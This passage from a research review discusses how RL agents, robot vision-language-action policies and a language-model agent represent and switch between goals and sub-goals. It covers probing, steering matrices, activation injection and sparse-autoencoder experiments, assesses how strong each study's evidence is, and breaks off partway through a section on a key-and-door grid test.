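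These findings come from one small network in one game, and mostly from one of the 60 copies saved during training. The map of regions appeared in other copies, but the roles of individual channels changed from copy to copy. The contrast with the cheese network's dedicated channels is hard to interpret because the two networks differ in depth and training as well as in the number of objects they had to deal with.

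### Which features turn an object into a target

Training in Heist teaches an agent which objects to pursue and in what order. In a new scene, the agent may meet objects it has never seen, and whether it pursues them depends on which features of its training targets it learned to respond to. Brown and Young (2026) studied this with several hundred small convolutional agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

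Each agent learned to reach one object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of eight by eight squares. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Some agents then trained to reach a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours and shapes absent from training, and counted how often it reached each object of a pair first in 100 episodes.

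The agents chose consistently between two unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating, and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object. The predictions were correct for about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least.

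They then built a model of how training produces these preferences. It describes each object as a list of features φ, with 1 for each feature that the object has and 0 for the others. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on an object φ, the model gives another object φ′ the value

V(φ′) = (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (τ · φ · SSᵀφ)

The matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another, and τ limits how strong a preference can become. Suppose that S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no confusion between features. Each weight is applied twice, so shape counts for 4 and colour for 1. After training on a red cross, the red cross has a value of 1/τ, a blue cross 0.8/τ, a red ring 0.2/τ and a blue ring 0, so the agent would walk past a red ring to reach a blue cross.

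The "latent variables" in Brown and Young's model are part of a description fitted to behaviour. Brown and Young did not look for them in the agents' activations, so their study shows which cues have an effect but not how the networks represent them.

Agents that trained on two objects in turn also kept some preference for the features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned much less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would tend to rely on the cross shape and learn little about black. The order of training had a real but small effect, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted behaviour almost as well. Each agent was trained only once, so differences between agents could partly be due to chance.

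### A villager where a tree trunk should be

VPT, a network with 250 million parameters, learned to play Minecraft by imitating 70,000 hours of human play and then by reinforcement learning, with a diamond pickaxe as the final objective. It nearly always begins by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. Everything that follows requires these logs, but chopping them was also rewarded, at about a twentieth of the rate for mining diamond ore. Because of that reward, VPT is a poor test of whether agents develop unrewarded objectives, though it is a better test of what triggers an objective they already have.

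Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, suspected that VPT recognised trees partly by their surroundings. Minecraft's villagers can wear brown clothes, so a villager under leaves might resemble a tree trunk. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they quickly ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then confined a villager with four invisible blocks and placed leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 blows.

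Jucys and colleagues concluded that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. In the terms used here, the scene presents the cue for chopping without the affordance. But their evidence is mainly behavioural, and the scene contained real logs just above the villager's head. In one recorded episode, VPT punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs.

The network also seems to distinguish the villager from a tree to some extent. Its probability of attacking is often above 99.99 per cent when it faces a real tree. When the researchers let the agent attack only if this probability exceeded 99 per cent, it left the villager alone and still chopped down a tree. The restriction did not solve the problem, because the agent later got stuck when it tried to dig.

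Unlike the maze networks, VPT remembers the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Two experiments indicate that the object in view can select the first objective in the sequence, but that later ones depend on more than the current picture. While the agent was chopping a tree, Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 frames with plain red, which in effect wiped its memory. The probability of attacking returned to almost 100 per cent within a few frames, so a tree directly ahead was enough to restart the chopping. But when they reset the memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything.

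The agent's inventory also affects its next objective. When the researchers gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start, it usually skipped the trees and went on to craft. But on their first attempt, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and they warn that single episodes like this are anecdotes.

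The preference for the blue key in 93 per cent of runs comes from one network, and another trained in the same way might show it much less. *MultiSTEVE-1s* describes 140 versions of VPT trained to follow instructions by the same procedure, with only the randomness of training varied. They were about equally good at familiar tasks, but in one setting, one of them killed villagers in less than 5 per cent of cases and another in nearly 50 per cent. Agents whose starting weights differed by a single bit varied almost as much in behaviour as agents with entirely different random starts.

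## Internal directions that start and stop an intermediate objective

None of the edits to the maze agents could reliably send an agent to a chosen object, keep it on course and then let it move on to the next one. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google came much closer in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025). They trained a matrix for each sub-goal and switched it on inside a network without changing the network's own weights. The network then pursued that sub-goal until they switched to the next matrix.

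This is the most direct evidence so far that researchers can control an intermediate objective from inside a network. But the network learned by imitation rather than from reward, and the matrices needed their own training, so it is unclear where the sub-goals came from.

### Imitating agents with hidden sub-goals

The network is a sequence model trained on recordings of agents moving around. Like a language model, it learns to predict what comes next, mainly each agent's next action. The recordings contain only the agents' observations and actions, with no rewards, task descriptions or sub-goal labels.

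Experts produced the recordings by visiting coloured squares in a set order. Some moved through a grid world, and others controlled the simulated four-legged ant. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode. The colours, the walls and the agent's starting point moved between episodes, so the model could not memorise a route.

| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 by 7 squares, 4 walls | 4 by 4 squares, 1 wall |
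| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Action | A step in one of 4 directions | Forces on 8 joints |
| One sub-goal | Two colours in a fixed order | One colour |
| Recorded tasks | 16, with 3 sub-goals each | 16, with 3 sub-goals each |
| Test task | 6 sub-goals | 4 sub-goals |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |

The experts were given their sub-goals. In the grid world, a program calculated the shortest route through the colours. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning, giving it the direction of the shortest route as an extra input and rewarding it for moving that way. This expert succeeded 80 per cent of the time on the recorded tasks and 70 per cent on the test task. The researchers therefore knew which sub-goal each recorded step served, which is rarely possible with trained agents.

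The test task is harder than its length suggests because every change of sub-goal in it is new to the model. Both environments have four sub-goals, and in the recordings each is followed by only two of the other three. The test task uses only the transitions that never occur in the recordings. When the unmodified model followed its own predictions, its chance of completing a test task was on the order of one in a million.

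### Reading the current sub-goal

Each layer of these networks adds its output to a shared vector of 256 numbers, called the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes on six-layer grid-world models to predict the expert's current sub-goal from the residual stream at a single time step. Accuracy was about 30 per cent in the early layers and jumped to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four sub-goals.

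One of the probes read the residual stream before the first layer, where it contains little more than the current observation, so this probe is close to an observation baseline. Probes on later layers did better, and in that sense the model passes the decoding test.

But the model also has access to earlier observations, and a simple record of them would often be enough to identify the current sub-goal. Suppose the sub-goals are "red, then blue", "green, then yellow", and so on. Once the agent has stepped on red, it must be going to blue, so the last colour visited identifies the sub-goal. Between sub-goals, the last colour narrows the options to two. If all six walks in a recorded task take about equally long, someone who remembered only the last colour could name the current sub-goal about 71 per cent of the time. A probe score of 50 per cent therefore does not show that the activations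 encode anything about the future beyond what the agent's past path implies.

The timing test is even harder for this model to pass. The probe became more confident of the right sub-goal as the expert's walk went on, because the first few steps towards one colour are often the first few steps towards another. The model was inferring the expert's destination from the steps the expert had already taken. This is useful for prediction, but the timing test requires the model to represent the sub-goal before the steps towards it.

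### One matrix for each sub-goal

The interventions provide much stronger evidence than the probes. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and inserted a controller between two of its layers, which changed the residual stream e at every step:

e ← e + U·e

Each sub-goal has its own 256 by 256 matrix U. In the grid world, U has rank at most 16, so it reads only 16 combinations of the activations and writes only 16 combinations back.

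Most steering adds the same fixed vector at every step. Here, the change depends on the activations. A toy network with three activations illustrates the difference. The first is −1 if blue is to the left and +1 if it is to the right, the second does the same for red, and the third determines which way the agent goes. A fixed vector that adds 1 to the third activation always pushes the agent to the right. A matrix that copies the first activation into the third pushes the agent toward blue, whichever side it is on.

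A fixed vector can also encode a destination if the network already has a variable for that destination. If one activation in the toy network meant "go to blue" and later layers computed the route, adding a constant to that activation would be enough. A successful matrix is therefore weaker evidence about what the network already represents than a successful fixed vector would be. Kobayashi and colleagues did not compare the two.

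They trained each matrix on recordings of an expert, labelled with the current sub-goal. Whenever the expert was pursuing sub-goal g, they switched on the matrix for g and adjusted it so that the model better predicted the expert's next action, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. On the test task, they switched on the matrices in the right order, and the model completed the longer, newly ordered sequences at a high rate.

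This result is hard to explain as a general disturbance of the network, because a single step onto the wrong colour ends the episode. Each matrix had to send the agent to that matrix's own colours, around walls in new places, while the agent still walked competently, as the steering test requires. In the grid world, the same matrix also stayed on while the agent visited two colours in turn, so some other part of the network must have tracked whether the agent had reached the first.

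The researchers still used the correct labels to choose when to start and stop each sub-goal. At this stage, the experiment shows that the network can carry out a sub-goal that somebody selects for it.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

Kobayashi and colleagues found that probes could decode the sub-goal from the middle of the network to the end, although accuracy fell again near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps. Control worked best in the middle of the network. These results held in both environments and for networks of different depths.

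Their explanation is that the network turns a sub-goal into an action over several layers. Reaching blue might require walking around a wall, and the layers after the middle have to compute that route. Information about the sub-goal is still available to a controller near the output, but too few layers remain to turn a new sub-goal into a sensible step. A controller near the input acts before the network has finished processing the scene.

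The 24-block Sokoban network showed a similar mismatch between probing and steering. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest probe score may therefore steer too late in the network to have any effect, and wrongly conclude that the network does not use the variable. A similar problem could partly explain the failure to steer the Craftax agent.

### Finding sub-goals without labels

So far the researchers had supplied the sub-goals and specified when to switch between them. They then built a second network, the metacontroller, to find both from unlabelled recordings. It sits inside the frozen model and works in four steps.

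1. An encoder reads the model's activations over the whole recording, including its future, and at each moment proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers.
2. A switching unit outputs a number β between 0 and 1, using only the past and present.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the code it was already using: z = β·z̃ + (1 − β)·z_previous.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code z into a matrix U, which changes the residual stream as before.

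The switching unit controls when one objective stops and another starts. If the first number in the current code is 0.8 and the encoder proposes −0.4, a β of 0.02 gives a new value of 0.776, almost the same as the old one. A β of 0.98 gives −0.376, close to the proposed value.

The encoder needs to see the future during training for the same reason that the probes struggled early in each walk: the expert's first steps do not settle where it is going. But this creates a temptation to cheat, because an encoder that has seen the whole recording could simply pass on the next action at every step. The training objective discourages this by charging for information:

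L = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ) + α · KL(proposal at t, standard Gaussian) ]

The first term is the error in predicting the expert's actions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proposal's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and α sets the weight of this penalty. A proposal that the switching unit will discard can stay at the standard distribution and add no penalty. Sending a new code only when the expert changes course therefore improves the predictions with the smallest penalty.

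Kobayashi and colleagues did not penalize frequent switching, yet β stayed close to 0 for most of each recording and jumped close to 1 at a few moments, which coincided with the real changes of sub-goal. They call the match for the ant "essentially perfect", but support this with example recordings and give no overall score.

An informal replication also supports the segmentation. The PyPI page for *metacontroller-pytorch*, an independent open-source version of the method, credits a contributor with reproducing interpretable segments in BabyAI, a different grid world, but gives no figures. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, work on the code began on 27 December 2025, and by early February contributors had fixed an error in the inputs to the switching unit. Their version of the coloured-squares environment was still unfinished. No independent team appears to have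 published a replication of the controllers or the ant experiments.

### Forcing a switch at an arbitrary moment

If a code means "go to blue", it should work in a new scene and while the ant is already going somewhere else. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant run with randomly chosen codes. When it visited only one colour, they saved the code active at the time. They then inserted the saved codes into other runs.

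The ant turned towards blue in every illustrated run, sometimes doubling back to do so, but the measured effect is much smaller.

| Intervention | Success without the code | Success with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a colour's code at step 30, in a new layout | 23% | 36% |
| Insert a code for a second colour that never followed the first in training | 10% | 24% |

The codes clearly had some influence, but the ant still failed to reach the chosen colour in most runs. The effect is much weaker than the illustrated examples alone suggest.

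Part of the weakness may come from how the codes were collected. An ant running on a random code can wander onto blue by accident, so a saved code may not have meant "go to blue" at all. The experts also rarely turned back from one colour to go to another, so the model had little training on such switches, which may have weakened the effect further. A cleaner test could check these explanations by taking codes from recordings in which the expert's sub-goal was known, or by switching the labelled matrices at the same awkward moments.

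It would also help to know how often the ant reaches blue with an unrelated code. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) used this kind of control when steering how often language models switch during a search through related concepts. It replaced the steering vector with a random vector of the same length, orthogonal to the original. The equivalent for the ant would be a code for red. If that code also increased visits to blue, perhaps by keeping the ant moving, the 13-point gain would not be specific to the sub-goal.

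### Reinforcement learning inside the activations

The usual test of a sub-goal is whether it helps the agent reach a more distant goal. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore gave the system the test task with a single reward of 1 for visiting all the colours in the right order, and no reward for partial progress. They did not tell it the order.

A new policy that uses only past information replaces the encoder, which requires future information. The policy chooses a code, the frozen model acts under the resulting matrix, and the policy chooses again only when the switching unit signals a change. Training adjusts only the new policy. This method is called "internal RL" because the original model is part of the new policy's environment, and the policy's actions are changes to that model's activations.

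The method makes the search much smaller. An ordinary policy controlling the ant chooses eight joint forces at each of up to 500 steps, or up to 4,000 numbers per episode. The new policy chooses 32 numbers, with one code for each of the four sub-goals. Randomly varying the codes also makes the ant try the colours in different orders, while varying the joint forces mostly changes how it walks.

Learning from a success also becomes easier. When reward arrives only at the end, the algorithm has to credit every choice that came before it, and each random choice adds noise to the estimate. Kobayashi and colleagues show mathematically that in ordinary training this noise grows with the number of steps, but that it doesn't when the algorithm credits the code directly.

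Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. For the ant, the researchers measured success relative to the expert's own 70 per cent. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's actions almost never found a success to learn from.
- CompILE, an earlier method that also divides unlabelled recordings into segments, failed as well.
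- A metacontroller forced to choose a new code at every step succeeded fairly often at the beginning but did not improve.
- A metacontroller trained together with the model, instead of inside a frozen one, stayed close to zero.

The third result is the most informative about starting and stopping an objective. The system's early successes show that it had useful codes, but it did not keep them long enough to learn which ones had mattered. Keeping an objective until the agent achieves it seems to help learning, whether or not it improves any single action.

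In the trained system, the intermediate colours are purely instrumental, since only the last one brings a reward. This makes the system more like the key and the gem than most of the agents discussed so far. But its designers built a place for the sub-goal, the code z, and a mechanism for holding it there, and training supplied the content. The maze agent would have had to develop all three by itself.

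### Did the controllers reveal a sub-goal or install one?

The toy network shows why this question is hard. Before the edit, it had activations for where blue is, where red is and which way to go, but no variable for "go to blue". The matrix connected the activations for blue's location to those for direction, and the agent went to blue. The sub-goal was in the matrix, though someone who saw only the agent's behavior might think the matrix had switched on a latent sub-goal already in the network.

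Success on new sequences shows that each controller works regardless of what came before. That would also be true if the controller had installed the sub-goal itself, so the result does not rule out this possibility. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the controller's training the same and vary the network.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared controllers built on models that had been trained differently. Controllers generalised better when the underlying model had trained for longer. Moderate weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, also helped, but too much was harmful. Some models with very little training in predicting the next observation never became controllable, although the researchers suspect this was a quirk of their environment. These differences should have mattered less if a small matrix could install a sub-goal in any network.

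The controllers also needed little training. In the grid world, they trained for less than one per cent as many steps as the model had. They must have relied heavily on skills the model already had, such as getting around walls. But the skill of reaching a given place is different from a variable that represents which place to go to, and more training probably improves both.

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the metacontroller and the model together, instead of keeping the model frozen, the switches no longer matched the sub-goals. For most settings of α, the metacontroller switched only once, at the very beginning. So the recordings and the metacontroller's design were not enough to produce the right segments. The frozen model also contributed something, which the researchers take to be an internal representation that already lines up with the sub-goals.

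The result could also be explained by the model being frozen. A model that is still being trained can learn to interpret one code as a description of the whole journey, so it does not need later switches. A frozen model cannot learn new interpretations, so the metacontroller has to send it instructions it can already follow. On this reading, the result shows that the model responds well to instructions lasting about one sub-goal. That would still be evidence about the model's structure, but it would not show that the model generates such instructions without the metacontroller.

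Further experiments would help show whether the network computes the sub-goal itself. One is to steer with the vectors from the linear probes, which were trained only to detect the sub-goal, not to produce the behaviour. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban, and it is the main reason their evidence for an existing plan is harder to dismiss. Another is to copy activations from a run in which the model is walking to red into a run in which it is walking to blue. If the model changes course, the cause must be something the network computed itself, because no controller was trained to produce that result.

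The last experiment would train a controller for an objective that the experts never had. In the grid world, the experts always visited the two colours of a sub-goal in the same order, so the new objective would be to visit them in reverse. If a matrix for the reverse order were just as easy to train, controllers of this kind could install objectives, and their success with the familiar ones would be weak evidence of what the model already had. If it were much harder to train, the familiar sub-goals would have a special status inside the network.

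### From many agents to one goal

Even if the controllers found existing variables, the training data made this model unusually likely to develop them. All the colours are visible from the start, and the same scene can begin a walk to any of them, so the model can't predict the expert's steps well without some estimate of where the expert is heading. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the training as imitating agents whose goals the model has to infer.

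An agent trained by reward to reach one gem is under no such pressure, because the picture may already determine what it should do next. The Sokoban agents probably stored plans because finding a good push takes a lot of computation, rather than because of this pressure. The result for imitators therefore may not hold for agents trained on a single reward. Language models are more like the imitators, since they learn from text by many people with many purposes, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test one and say that their results come from a deliberately controlled setting.

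The study also barely tests how the scene affects the ant's objectives. The ant's arrival at a colour can end an objective, and the switching unit detects this from the activations. But no colour appears or disappears during a walk, and the task sets the order of the visits. A simple extension would be to hide blue behind a wall and reveal it while the ant was on its way to red. Without changing the policy's code, the experimenters could then see whether the switching unit reacted when blue came into view, and whether the ant changed course even if the unit did not react.

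## When the scene outweighs the instruction

Unlike the ant's network, many robot policies and language-model agents receive their goal as a written instruction, so an experimenter can change either the instruction or the scene while keeping the other fixed. If a policy carries out the right task when the instruction is missing, something in the scene must have determined which task it performed.

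A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they get no reward for intermediate steps. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested five VLAs with between 450 million and 7 billion parameters, mostly in simulation. Three of them have a separate "action expert", a network that produces the movements using what a vision-language model has extracted from the images and instruction.

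### Taking the instruction away

Most of the tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in suites of ten. The tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes putting the bowl on the stove from turning the stove on. In the Object suite, the objects vary from task to task, and the scene gives strong clues about what to do.

Grant and colleagues left each scene unchanged and replaced the instruction with a "counterfactual prompt", such as an empty line, a negated instruction or one that named a different object. The table shows how often four of the policies completed the original task.

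| Policy | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty instruction | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.2% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Without an instruction, none of the four policies succeeded in much more than 10 per cent of Goal episodes, the rate a policy would achieve by performing the same task perfectly every time. In the Object suite, however, OpenVLA-OFT put the right object in the basket in 48 of 50 episodes without an instruction or any other input that named the object.

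The fifth policy, SmolVLA, behaved differently. With an empty instruction, its success rate on the Object suite fell from 89.2 per cent to zero, with no successes in 500 episodes. Another version of SmolVLA, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, dropped only from 85 to 82 per cent success on the easy tasks, but from 62 to 41 per cent on the hard ones. How well the scene can replace the instruction therefore depends on the policy and its training as well as on the scene.

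An empty instruction is also an unusual input, and a policy might fail on it only because its training included none. Naming the wrong object avoids this problem. When the instruction named a different object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60 to 90 per cent of episodes in the Object suite, and GR00T did so in 50 per cent. With the same change in the Goal suite, X-VLA completed the original task in 4 to 10 per cent of episodes and GR00T in none.

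When instructed not to do the task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. This is weaker evidence that the scene overrides language, because the negated instruction still named the task. The policy may have responded to those words and ignored the "not".

Information about the instruction does reach the later layers, where linear probes distinguished the kinds of prompt with over 99 per cent accuracy in every model. The information could be decoded even where it had little effect on behaviour, as with the rhymes that language models encoded at the line break.

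### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

To find out what a policy's activations contain while it carries out a task, Grant and colleagues extended activation patching from a single prediction to a whole episode. They call this four-step method activation injection.

1. Let the policy complete task A in scene A, and record the activations H of certain layers at every time step.
2. Start the policy on task B in scene B.
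3. At each time step t, replace the activations in those layers with the ones recorded at the same step of task A, so that H_t(B) ← H_t(A).
4. Compare the resulting movements with those the policy normally makes in task A and task B.

The researchers reasoned that a policy with a concept of its task would use the new scene to find the right object, while one replaying coordinates would repeat its path from task A.

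The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

Δ = cos(injected action, action in A) − cos(injected action, action in B)

If the two similarities are 0.90 and 0.40, Δ is 0.50 and the step counts for task A. If they are 0.62 and 0.60, Δ is 0.02, which the researchers treat as a tie because it is within 0.05 of zero. The override rate is the share of non-tied steps that count for A.

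| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |

Grant and colleagues report that π0.5 followed the other task's path in 99.6 per cent of the 1,968 episodes. When they injected random vectors of the same size instead of the recorded activations, the override rate was 45.5 per cent over 200 episodes, which is close to chance. The result for π0.5 therefore depends on the content of the activations.

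The overall override rates for GR00T and SmolVLA are close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, but they combine very different results. SmolVLA's rate was 78.6 per cent with injection into the action expert and 25.6 per cent with injection into the vision-language model. GR00T's ranged from 85.6 per cent in the Goal suite to 33.3 per cent in a suite of longer tasks. Its overall rate was only 6.7 per cent when the researchers compared gripper velocity.

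The figure for X-VLA is also less reliable, because 60 per cent of its steps were ties. With ties included, the rates for the three strongest models ranged from 52.8 to 99.6 per cent. Only 0.3 per cent of π0.5's steps were ties, so excluding them barely changed its rate.

Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which the layers of the action expert alternate between taking in information from the vision-language model and processing the planned actions. The resistance could also be due to a weaker intervention. In the other models, they replaced the whole residual stream at the chosen layers. SmolVLA's code made this difficult, so they replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the stream.

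### A stored movement or a destination

The clearest demonstration used a real robot arm, a UR10e, running a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for seven tabletop tasks. The tasks included putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When Grant and colleagues instructed the arm to move the toy but injected activations from the stacking task, it made the stacking movements in 26 of 26 runs. When they instructed it to stack the blocks but injected activations from the toy task, it moved the toy in 18 of 26. The arm never switched tasks in 49 runs without injection, and switched once in 48 runs when random vectors were injected.

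They then moved the object needed for the injected task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the object's old position. It picked up another block if one was there, and otherwise closed on empty air.

A sub-goal such as "get the toy" should still direct the agent to the toy after somebody moves it. The linear sub-goal controllers sent their agents to a colour wherever it was, but the injected activations sent the arm to a particular place. They determined where the gripper went and when it closed, and the new picture did not change either. They therefore look more like a stored movement, which Grant and colleagues call a "coordinate-bound motor program". The researchers did not try shifting the whole scene at once, so the coordinates might be relative to something else in the scene rather than absolute.

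The choice of layers, however, made this outcome likely. The injection overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0) at all 50 positions from which the network produces its planned actions. This erased whatever the earlier layers had computed about the new scene just before the network converted its activations into movement. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the random noise from which π0.5 generates its actions, which brings the procedure even closer to playing back a recording.

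A policy with a sub-goal in its earlier layers could therefore have produced the same result. It would use the sub-goal and the picture to compute a path, and its last two layers might contain only that path. Without injection, the arm reached for the object in its new position, so the policy was using the picture to find its target.

Behavioural tests give some independent support to the idea of stored movements. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that slightly moves the objects in LIBERO. π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time on it, and two other VLAs always failed. But a policy could also fail this test because it misjudges where the object is, even though it is looking for the right one.

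The vision-language model contains something closer to a goal. In one set of Goal episodes, π0.5 succeeded 90 per cent of the time with an instruction and 6 per cent without one. Injecting the vision-language activations from a run with the correct instruction raised success back to 80 per cent. The action expert was still running on the current scene, so it was not simply replaying old movements.

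In a further test, the researchers edited the vision-language activations only at the positions of the missing instruction. This restored the choice of goal in four of the five architectures, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The edits had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway.

These edits replace an instruction that a person would normally give, so the variable they change represents the stated goal. They do not show a separate variable for an intermediate step, such as grasping the bowl before putting it on the stove. A useful next experiment would move the bowl and then make the same edit. If the arm went to the bowl's new position, the edit would have specified an object, and the rest of the network would have found it.

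### Features that track the arm's movement

To look for such steps inside a VLA, researchers need a way to decide when one ends and another begins. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the motion of the gripper. A program reduced each recorded path to a few points, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the original path. These points tend to fall where the arm approaches, grasps, carries or releases something. The researchers grouped similar moments from different episodes of a task into "events", based on the camera images, the state of the arm and how far the episode had progressed. They kept the events that occurred in at least half of the episodes.

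They then trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and π0.5 and scored every feature by how sharply its activity changed near an event. A feature could score highly by spiking briefly, or by switching on or off and staying that way. The researchers defined the events without using the autoencoders, so the features had no influence on the events they were meant to explain. But the method finds candidate moments from the gripper's path, so it cannot detect a change of objective that leaves the path unchanged. Jin and colleagues give a switch between objects as an example of what it could miss.

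To test whether the policies used these features, they set one feature at a time to zero throughout an episode. The table gives average success rates, with ranges where they tested several layers.

| Where the feature is | No change | Features that change at events | Features with the highest average activity | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
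| π0.5, vision-language model | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the features tied to events mattered more than those that were merely active. In π0.5's action expert, suppressing almost any prominent feature made the policy fail, and in the example Jin and colleagues illustrate, the arm became unstable. Such a collapse fails the steering test. Part of the damage accumulated over time. In a follow-up at the expert's last layer, the policy succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time when suppression lasted the whole episode, compared with 71.1 per cent when it covered only the final 30 steps.

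A feature for a sub-goal should matter most in the task that has that sub-goal. Jin and colleagues chose features from events in one task, then suppressed them in that task and in a different one. Suppression lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. For the action expert, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features seem to correspond to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping, whatever the object.

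The features also had only a modest advantage over simpler directions in the activations. With changes of matched size, partly suppressing an event feature in the action expert reduced success from 99 to 77 per cent. Success fell to 79.5 per cent with a direction found by principal component analysis and to 89 per cent with a random direction. None of these changes had a clear effect on OpenVLA.

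Amplifying two features in the action expert made the arm lift a bowl higher, by 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres on average, and the arm still completed the task every time. One of the two features came from a random sample rather than from the ranking. Lift height is a property of a movement, so controlling it does not establish that the policy has a sub-goal either.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether amplifying a feature could produce a lift that the instruction did not call for. They gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction that involved no handling of objects. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 episodes, another case of the scene prompting a task. Amplifying a feature that had made the arm lift the bowl higher in an earlier test had no such effect under this instruction. The edit multiplies the feature's current activity, so it can't activate an inactive feature.

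### Why the colour vectors failed

An earlier steering method, which Bear Häon and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds directions using words instead of events. It compares vectors that the layers of a VLA write into the residual stream with the model's vocabulary. A vector close to "red", "crimson" and "scarlet" should represent the colour red.

Jin and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm that had learned to approach red or yellow chips. They instructed it to "approach the chips" and strengthened six vectors for one of the colours. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those from strengthening six random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect.

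The experiment does not isolate the reason, but it may lie in how the method chooses vectors. The method selects them by closeness to the word "red", which indicates what a vector would contribute if the model were producing text. The action expert, however, controls the arm and receives information from the vision-language model only indirectly. Suppressing single features of that model also had little effect. A vector could therefore help the model represent redness without making red things a target. With only ten runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

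Grant and colleagues think their account predicts the failure, because controlling what a policy aims for should require changing the pathway that selects the goal. But the colour vectors came from the vision-language model, which they say is that pathway. The failure therefore fits their account only if the method changed the pathway in the wrong places or too weakly.

Steering the action expert works better when the aim is to perform the same task more reliably. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, recorded activations from successful and failed attempts, then filtered the expert's activations to keep the patterns typical of success. The average success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on real robots. This suggests that the activations contain useful information that the policy does not fully exploit.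 Because the task stayed the same, the result does not show that the activations represent a choice between objectives.

### A language model with a key in view

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used locked doors and keys to study a language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, a text grid with one symbol for each square. The model could see the whole grid. It reasoned in writing before each move, then chose up, down, left or right.

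In grids without keys, the model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest boards and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's choices did not seem to depend on accidental features of the layout.

The researchers then built three kinds of grid, each with a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. In the second, they removed the door and left the key. The third had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them.

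| | Locked door | No door | Two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100.0% | 98.9% | 71.4% |
| Took the key | 100.0% | 17.0% | 67.3% |

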